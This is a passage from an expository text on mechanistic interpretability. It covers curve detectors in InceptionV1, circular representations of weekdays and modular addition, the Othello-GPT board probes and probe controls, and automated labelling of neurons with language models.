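The evidence about the curve detectors comes close to the decipherers' standard of redundant proof, because a biased sample of photographs would not affect the drawings, and a mistake in the hand labels would not affect the weights. However, the structural arguments are not fully independent of the behavioural ones. Researchers can interpret the weights into a 3b neuron only if they already have labels for the neurons in 3a, and those labels come from the same behavioural methods. This is less of a problem in an early layer like 3b, because researchers can trace the connections back through a few layers to the pixels, which need no label.

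Olah and colleagues took several of their methods from neuroscience and believe their evidence meets that field's standards. They accept that a second, rare stimulus may also activate the neurons.

Studying curves also made the work easier, because a short program can vary a curve's radius, orientation or colour while keeping the other two fixed. There is no similar way to draw and vary a concept such as "British writer".

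This advantage shrinks quickly even within InceptionV1. Neuron 406 in the next layer, 4a, appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other orientations. In photographs, it is active on the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" is a better label. Cammarata and colleagues say that deciding whether a neuron at this depth detects a shape or an object is a judgement call. For a neuron that seems to detect dogs' heads, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering heads from a 3D model, which takes far more effort than drawing an arc.

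Later work has revised the claim that the ten neurons cover every orientation. The original plots had two large gaps, which the researchers partly attributed to "double curve" neurons that respond to two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer and tested the resulting features on drawn curves. Some features matched the known neurons, and others filled gaps between them. One double curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an autoencoder error. The network seems to have a fuller set of curve detectors than the ten neurons, but some of them are directions rather than individual neurons.

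### Critics of optimised images

The first of the seven arguments has attracted the most criticism. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, where each neuron stands for a known category. If an optimised image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category and 0 is that between photographs from different categories. In the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. They also built networks whose optimised images were unrelated to how the units responded to photographs.

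Suppose we know only which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and what those activations are. If we guess (f_max + f_min)/2 for every other input, we are never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general, because another network can have the same two extremes and behave quite differently on other inputs.

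The experiment provides little evidence about the curve detectors, which are only a few layers from the input. The theorem applies to them, but the photographs and drawings supply the activations between the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. If we follow that advice, the other six arguments still make a good case for the curve detectors.

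### Hand-picked neurons and random ones

Another objection is that ten neurons that detect a simple shape are an unrepresentative sample. The researchers expected to spend a week on them but spent months, and the network has roughly seven thousand units. They reply that the full investigation was unusual and that they understood the basics of these neurons at first glance.

Olah and colleagues also describe a family of neurons that nobody had predicted, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They say all seven methods can be adapted to these neurons. But they also report a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they call such neurons a major challenge. They called their evidence that curve detectors exist in other networks, such as AlexNet and VGG19, anecdotal.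 *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since applied the drawn-curve test to features in vision transformers, which have largely replaced networks like InceptionV1.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided hand-picking by choosing 767 units at random from nine models. Participants saw example images that strongly activated a unit and others that barely did, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The new photographs were the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Participants were right about 80% of the time when the examples were natural images, compared with 50% for guessing, and did worse when the examples were optimised images. For two of the models, the researchers made the choice slightly harder by using photographs from just inside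 the extremes. Accuracy then fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with optimised ones.

Even the 80% probably overstates how much the examples revealed about the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test on two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on the other, presumably by ruling out whatever resembled the barely activating examples.

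This test takes much less effort than months of study, but Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running it on every unit of InceptionV1 would still cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) later introduced an automatic measure that correlates well with the human results.

### Measurements from 2026

Colin and colleagues designed a test without a second option to rule out. Participants studied examples of a sparse autoencoder feature and then clicked where they thought it would be active in a new image. A score of 50 corresponds to a place with average activation, and 100 to the most active place. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in a separate task, in which they described features in words. The researchers tested six vision transformers:

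| Model | Training | Location score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features least well. Features active in small, compact regions were easier to interpret, which may be another reason interpreting curve detectors went so well.

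These scores probably overstate how much of each model people can interpret. The researchers tested only the features that mattered most to the model's predictions, excluding any active on more than a tenth of image patches. Someone can also click on a dog's head without knowing whether the feature responds to ears, fur or dogs. The written descriptions matched the images only moderately, with an average similarity of 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.19 for mismatched pairs and about 0.35 for the best matches.

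Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used a language model both to propose a label for each feature from captions of image patches and to predict the feature's activations on other images from that label. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The captions lose visual detail, which may partly explain the low correlations. In a small user study, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human participants, but the study covered only two features. All 27 autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 89% of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features have simple labels.

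## Weekdays and numbers arranged in circles

The ten curve detectors each prefer a different orientation, so together their preferences span a circle. Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle. When researchers collect a model's activations for the seven days and plot them in the right plane, the days lie on a ring in calendar order. The ring encodes the day of the week, but the one language model in which researchers have closely traced the calculation does not work out "two days after Monday" by moving two places round the ring.

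### Addition modulo 113

The clearest case of arithmetic on a circle comes from a small network trained only to add modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network eventually got nearly all the others right, and the researchers worked out how it computed them.

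The embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the previous one. Eight steps make almost a full turn, so the neighbours of 0 on this circle are 8 and 105.

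To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. The attention and MLP layers do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The unembedding then gives each candidate answer c a score that is roughly the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies w. Every term equals 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. With five equally weighted frequencies, the correct answer scores 5 and no other number scores more than about 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far from the correct one on another.

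The weights fit this account closely. The matrix that converts the network's 512 neurons into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When they instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

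### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with circular embeddings don't all add angles. They trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which doesn't depend on the input. Both learned circular embeddings. The ordinary transformer added angles, a method they call the clock. The other used a method they call the pizza, which starts by averaging the two numbers' points on the circle.

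A 12-hour dial shows how the pizza works. The average of 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre to 3, as does the average of 1 and 5 or any other pair whose sum is 6. The network therefore only has to determine which line the average is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like pizza slices. This method needs only an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLUs, whereas the clock has to multiply its inputs. But it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

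Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. Under the pizza method, the score of the correct answer contains an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. The scores of the network with constant attention showed this pattern. When the researchers kept only one circle of its embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network handles opposite pairs by using several circles with different step sizes. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

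### Days and months in language models

A ring takes up two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. To find such structures, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) sorted the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned for GPT-2 into 1,000 groups of similar directions. They then rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time. One group produced a ring of weekdays, another a ring of months, and a third a ring of twentieth-century years.

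The researchers tested whether models use the rings with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a probe that maps the activation at the day's name to that day's point on a circle. They then moved the point to the position of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of the open-weight models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

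This is good evidence that those models read the day from the ring, but it doesn't show how they add two days to it. GPT-2 also has the rings, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and guessing would get about 7. A ring can also arise for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that a simple word-embedding model trained on such text places the months on a closed loop, and found the loop in embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

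Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates months by adding numbers rather than by moving around the ring. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The researchers showed this by copying part of the activation from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model then output the predicted sum, here 14, or sometimes that sum plus 100. It never output a month. When they copied from the 6 + 8 prompt into a month question, the model answered February.

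The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one MLP layer, do much of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Ablating them cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain addition and from 92% to 41% on weekday questions with offsets of up to seven days. These neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, but none with a period of 7 or 12. A ring for the answer appears only several layers later.

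The model's mistakes also fit this account. It was always right when the answer fell in the same calendar year, as in three months after June, but only 55% of the time when the count passed December. A model that just rotated a ring would do equally well on both. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only addition questions, so other models may calculate differently.

### Whether the space between days means anything

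Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on Mistral's ring and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented time continuously. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a smooth curve through such representations and reports that distances along the curve match distances between the model's outputs, which supports a similar interpretation.

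In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the weekday ring is really seven separate states. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B round the ring at constant speed in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. It changed smoothly only when they steered close to the output.

The shift towards neighbouring days did appear, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

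The steps are weaker evidence than the time-of-day test, because the words for the seven days account for part of the pattern. Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays have only seven separate values, so a quantity that varies continuously might behave differently.

### Numbers on a helix and position in a line

The last digits of numbers repeat in a cycle, as weekdays do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 in three language models as a helix that combines a straight line for size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this model, they gave GPT-J a sum and replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the sum with that different number by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the number's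 real activation and 6.13 when they used a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks, including division and multiplication, so it probably misses something about how the models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe the models add using the clock method, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles.

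A model can also represent a quantity that no word in the text names. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Suppose lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin" still fits, but "aluminum" does not, so the model has to track how many characters are in the line, even though its input consists of tokens.

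The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that spans about six dimensions, although a simple linear probe also predicts the count very well. Ten sparse features together cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, and Gurnee and colleagues compare them to curve detectors. Ablating the six dimensions did much more damage when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

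Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress using probes and interventions without looking at features. They were training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. Geometry helps most when researchers already know which quantity to plot.

### How many labellings fit a shape

In all these studies the researchers knew which input had produced each point. Someone who knew only that the seven points stood for the days of the week could label them in 5,040 ways. If neighbours on the ring are neighbours in the calendar, 14 remain, because Monday can go in any of seven places and the week can then run in either direction. These 14 labellings are rotations or reflections of one another, so if the points are evenly spaced, the distance between any two days is the same in all of them. Learning which point is Monday leaves two labellings,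 and learning one more day leaves one.

Months are slightly harder to label than weekdays. There are 24 possible labellings, and knowing where January is again leaves two. Learning where July is doesn't show which direction the months run, because July is directly opposite January.

A calculation can narrow down the possible labels more than a shape does. Suppose someone has the complete table of sums modulo 113, but with an arbitrary symbol in place of each number. Zero is easy to find, because it is the only number that leaves every other number unchanged when added. The other numbers are ambiguous, because multiplying every number by the same multiplier, modulo 113, keeps all the sums true. For example, multiplying by 8 turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 16 + 24 = 40. Any multiplier from 1 to 112 works, so 112 labellings fit the table.

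An interpreter of Nanda and colleagues' network who didn't have the true labels could therefore number the points of the frequency-14 circle in order. She would call the real 8 "1" or "112", depending on which direction she counted. The five frequencies would then be 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54, but every sum would still be correct and every ablation would have the same result.

| What the interpreter knows | Labellings that fit |
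|---|---|
| Seven points stand for the days | 5,040 |
| The ring follows the calendar | 14 |
| The ring and one day | 2 |
| The ring and two days | 1 |
| All sums modulo 113 | 112 |
| All sums modulo 113 and which symbol is 1 | 1 |
| All ordinary sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | 1 |

The last row shows that the ambiguity depends on how symmetrical the structure is. In ordinary addition, multiplying every number by 8 would take most of them out of the range, so the trick fails. The line-position curve has two ends, so at most its direction is ambiguous. Even the direction may be possible to determine, because the features cover wider ranges at higher counts, as in animals' sense of number.

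### Newman's objection and the anchors in a language model

Bertrand Russell held that we can know only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this is almost no knowledge, because we can impose any structure on any collection with enough members. For example, we can define a ring of seven books just by declaring which book comes after which.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. If Russell claims only that some relations with the right pattern exist, we learn little more than how many things there are. If he is describing the pattern of particular relations, we learn a lot about those relations but still not which thing is which.

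Findings about weekday rings are the more informative kind, because they concern a particular relation, distance in activation space. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest route through the seven average activations visits the days in calendar order. Seven points can be joined into a ring in 360 orders, so this would happen by chance once in 360 tries. But we can't tell from the distances which point is Monday. This is the ignorance that Lutz's second reading describes. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2022) defends Russell by arguing that structural knowledge is informative and may be the most we can hope for.

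Researchers who study language models can hope to learn more, because a model comes with links to a known language. They can type "Monday" and see which point responds, and the unembedding has a labelled row for each token. Engels and colleagues took their probe's labels from the prompts, so they never had to choose among the 14 labellings. Ventris would have needed a living scribe to supply such labels. These links only help a reader who already knows what "Monday" means.

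Questions with numbers constrain the labels less. An interpreter who knows what "one day after" means knows which way the week runs, but seven labellings still fit. Irregularities in text could also help. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, and the months still formed a ring, because many other words also depend on the time of year. Words for snow or harvest could therefore show where winter and autumn are on the ring, if someone can label those words. Attempts to match two models' whole spaces by shape rely on irregularities like these.

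There are fewer anchors in the middle of a model, where an activation may stand for something in neither the prompt nor the answer. One example is the number that Llama-3.1-8B assigns to a weekday before adding. Months have standard numbers, and August behaved like 8 when Feucht and colleagues copied activations into addition prompts. Weekdays don't, since some calendars start on Sunday and others on Monday. In the same experiment, three days after Wednesday came out as 10, which makes Wednesday 7 and Monday 5. But when the researchers steered the model with directions learned from plain addition, the results best fit Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They are confident that the model adds, because ablating the 28 neurons does so much damage, but they do not claim to know how it numbers the days.

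## The Othello board inside a language model

Board games give researchers a standard to check a model against, unlike weekdays, which have no standard numbers to compare a model's numbering with. The rules of Othello fix the state of every square after every move, so researchers who suspect that a network tracks the board can check it square by square. In the best-known study of this kind, researchers found a representation of the board but misdescribed it, because they looked for black and white discs. The network instead distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's.

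In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from a list of earlier ones, such as "D6, C4". It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. The data did not include the rules or any boards, and the tokens did not encode that D6 is next to D5.

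On new games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so the network was not just repeating memorised games.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white, given the activation x after some layer. They used two kinds:

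linear probe: scores = Wx

nonlinear probe: scores = W₁ ReLU(W₂x)

The matrix W has one row for each of the three answers. Each row is a direction, and the linear probe chooses the answer whose direction has the largest dot product with x. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can also combine several properties of x before it answers. These were the error rates at the best layer:

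| Probe for empty, black or white | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on one with random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not along simple directions.

The untrained network is an important control because a powerful enough probe could compute the board itself from the moves encoded in the activations, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about this experiment. Random weights also preserve some information about the moves, but the nonlinear probe could not compute the board from it.

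### From black and white to mine and theirs

The correction came from a weekend project that Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. While looking through the network's neurons, Nanda noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect white on D1 and black on E2 when Black was about to move, but black on D1 and white on E2 when White was. Both cases fit a single label, "D1 holds the opponent's disc and E2 holds the mover's own."

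This distinction makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, because if every disc on a board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's. The first two moves of a game show how differently the two vocabularies describe the same squares. Letters name rows and numbers name columns. At the start, D4 and E5 are black, while D5 and E4 are white. Black plays D6, which traps D5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which traps D4 and turns it white. In the table, "mine" means a disc of the player who moves next.

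| Square | After D6, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, theirs | white, theirs |
| D5 | black, theirs | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, theirs |
| E5 | black, theirs | black, mine |

E5 stayed black throughout but went from "theirs" to "mine", while D4 changed colour and stayed "theirs".

Suppose the network has one direction for whose disc is on a square and another for whose turn it is. Let r be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when r and t are equal. A linear probe working from these two directions can only compute a score of the form

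ar + bt + c

The two cases with a black disc score a + b + c and −a − b + c, and the two with a white disc score a − b + c and −a + b + c. Both pairs average c, so no choice of a, b and c can put both black cases above both white ones. A nonlinear probe can separate them, because ReLU(r + t) + ReLU(−r − t) equals 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe learned something like this. If so, the untrained network was a good control against the probe computing the whole board, but it could not reveal that the probe was computing the last step.

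In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on the same network. At the best layer, these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for linear probes that used colours and 98.7% for nonlinear ones. Before the paper came out, Chris Olah, lead author of *Zoom In*, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was working from a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

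### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board that the probe found, Li and colleagues edited that board in the network's activations. After Black opens with D6, for example, White's legal moves are C4, C6 and E6. If an edit to the activations turns D5 white, a network that uses the board should predict C4, D3, D7, E6 and F5, the legal moves on the edited board. No real game can reach that board, because Black's first move always leaves White with a single disc.

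Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of this kind on boards that no legal game can produce, and 1,000 on boards that some game can. They adjusted the activations at the latest move, little by little, until the nonlinear probe's output matched the edited board, and repeated this in each later layer. They then compared the edited board's N legal moves with the network's top N predictions, counting as errors both legal moves missing from the predictions and illegal moves among them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones.

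The success on impossible boards is especially good evidence, since the network cannot have seen such positions in training. However, the editing method was powerful enough to raise doubts about whether it resembled anything the network normally does. Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit, which adds a multiple of one probe direction to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

With d as the direction for "mine" or "yours", this edit cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02. An edit can succeed through a mechanism that the network does not normally use, so evidence from the unedited network still matters.

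For some of that evidence, Nanda and colleagues followed each move's embedding through the weights of the first layer's attention heads, which copy information between positions in the move sequence. The vector that a head adds for a played move points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 for the best-matching heads. So the weights alone indicate that "empty" means "not yet played". Some heads also attend only to the mover's own earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. This fits a network that sorts discs into the mover's and the opponent's, and would make little sense if it sorted them by colour.

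### What a probe's score can show

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, offer a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as tag 17 and "ran" as tag 3. The model has never encountered these tags, so the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then define

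selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe is hardly better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

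The control-task method assumes that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, even though another test suggested that the probing method itself learned little. Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the question. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the same random label to all activations at one position in a model's written reasoning, to test whether a probe is only detecting position.

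A probe can also score well because the answer is easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this for Othello by training classifiers on simple facts about the moves, such as who placed each disc and how long ago, without ever working out which discs changed colour. Their accuracy is a floor that a probe has to beat before its score says anything about flips. Since the moves determine the board completely, the ceiling is 100%, and the useful number is the share of the gap that a probe covers:

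share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

| Probe on Othello-GPT | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white, linear | 80% | 74% | −30% |
| Black or white, nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine or theirs, linear | 81% | 98.6% | 92% |

Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the earlier studies did, which probably explains the nonlinear probe's lower score. The linear probe for colours did worse than classifiers that took no input from the network and did not account for flipped discs. An accuracy of about 75% is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of colours, although it had looked like a partial success.

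None of these controls shows that the network uses the property a probe decodes. A probe may succeed because its target is correlated with another variable that the model does use, as Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) note in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* The nonlinear probe for black and white is an example, since a disc's colour can be worked out from whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine". Even editing the network with that probe worked well, because changing the decoded colour of a disc also changes whose disc it is.

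### The choice of vocabulary

Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on which quantity the investigator asks about. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second description is more natural if the network is calculating gravity. They warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

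Othello also tests the decipherers' condition of a known cultural context, because researchers know the game completely. This knowledge did not prevent the mistake and may even have encouraged it, since people usually describe an Othello board in black and white. Similarly, Arthur Evans's knowledge of Cretan religion led him to see a double axe in a sign for a vowel. But knowing the game made the mistake easy to correct. A short program can work out the board for millions of games, and swapping the two colour labels on alternate moves turns them into "mine" and "theirs", with a slight complication when a player has no legal move and has to pass. Relabelling millions of texts to find out whether a feature means "tea" or "British writer" would be much harder.

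The new vocabulary has also worked in other networks. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on several variants of the game, including some transformers on a mix of variants, and linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in each. But this vocabulary may not be the only one that works. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for whether a disc had just flipped, and subtracting such a direction reduced the errors on the edited board from 1.69 to 0.49. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate probes for each square miss some structure, because squares and colours are distinct concepts.

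### A world model or a collection of local rules

Li and colleagues presented their results as evidence that a network can learn a "world model" from sequences alone. Critics suspect that the network has instead learned a large collection of rules of thumb. The two sides disagree partly about what a world model is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which favours the world-model view, describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure. On that definition, two sequences of moves that produce the same board, with the same player to move, should lead to the same predictions.

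*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested this. The network trained on random games did well, but the one Li and colleagues had trained on championship games did not. It would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Yet nonlinear probes had read the board from that network's best layer with an error rate of only 9.4%. Being able to read the board from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network follows the rules in unfamiliar games.

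Even the network trained on random games looks less accurate if we consider all its predictions rather than only the top one. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves. It was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58.

The evidence for local rules comes mainly from individual neurons. In 2024, researchers found a neuron in the second layer that is active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but if B4 or C4 really belongs to the other player, later layers have to correct it. Unlike a person, the network doesn't apply this rule elsewhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for such neurons by fitting a decision tree to each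 neuron. According to Cao and colleagues, it found that neurons for the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

These findings are compatible with the model representing the board, because the rules in early layers build the board and those in later layers use it to work out moves. One might also expect a patchwork of rules from a transformer. A person would update the board after each move, but a network with eight layers cannot do 59 updates in a row, so it has to work out each position largely in parallel.

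The stronger challenge to the board's role comes from late in the game. If the network always worked out the board before choosing legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct moves sometimes appeared before the correct board, increasingly often as the board filled up. With few empty squares left, most of them legal, the network may be able to predict moves from simpler cues, such as which squares are empty and what surrounds them. But editing the network's internal board after move 30 still changed the predictions as expected, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network makes an initial prediction from the simpler cues, then uses the board to refine it in later layers.

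## Naming neurons and features from the text that activates them

Researchers looking for a representation of an Othello board in a network know in advance that there are 64 squares to find. They have no such list for a large language model, so they usually start with a neuron or feature and look for what the passages that activate it have in common. There are too many neurons and features to do this by hand, so another language model usually reads the passages and proposes a label. These labels tend to fit the examples they were based on, but many poorly describe what activates the neuron or feature in other text, and even an accurate label may also fit many other features.

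### How one language model labels another

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out the procedure that later work adapted. They labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, with the help of the much larger GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps for each neuron:

1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and show GPT-4 the 20 that activate the neuron most, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 writes a short label.
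2. A separate run of GPT-4, called the simulator, gets the label and some text without activations. It predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two:

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here a is the real activation at a token, s is the simulated one, ā and s̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all the tokens. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron has the label "tea" and the text is "She brewed tea and baked scones":

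| | She | brewed | tea | and | baked | scones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulated from "tea" | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 0.88. It would be 1 if the neuron were inactive on "scones", because the score depends only on the pattern of the numbers, not their size.

Bills and colleagues also defined a score that depends on what the neuron does to the output. They replace its real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much GPT-2 XL's predictions change:

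ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

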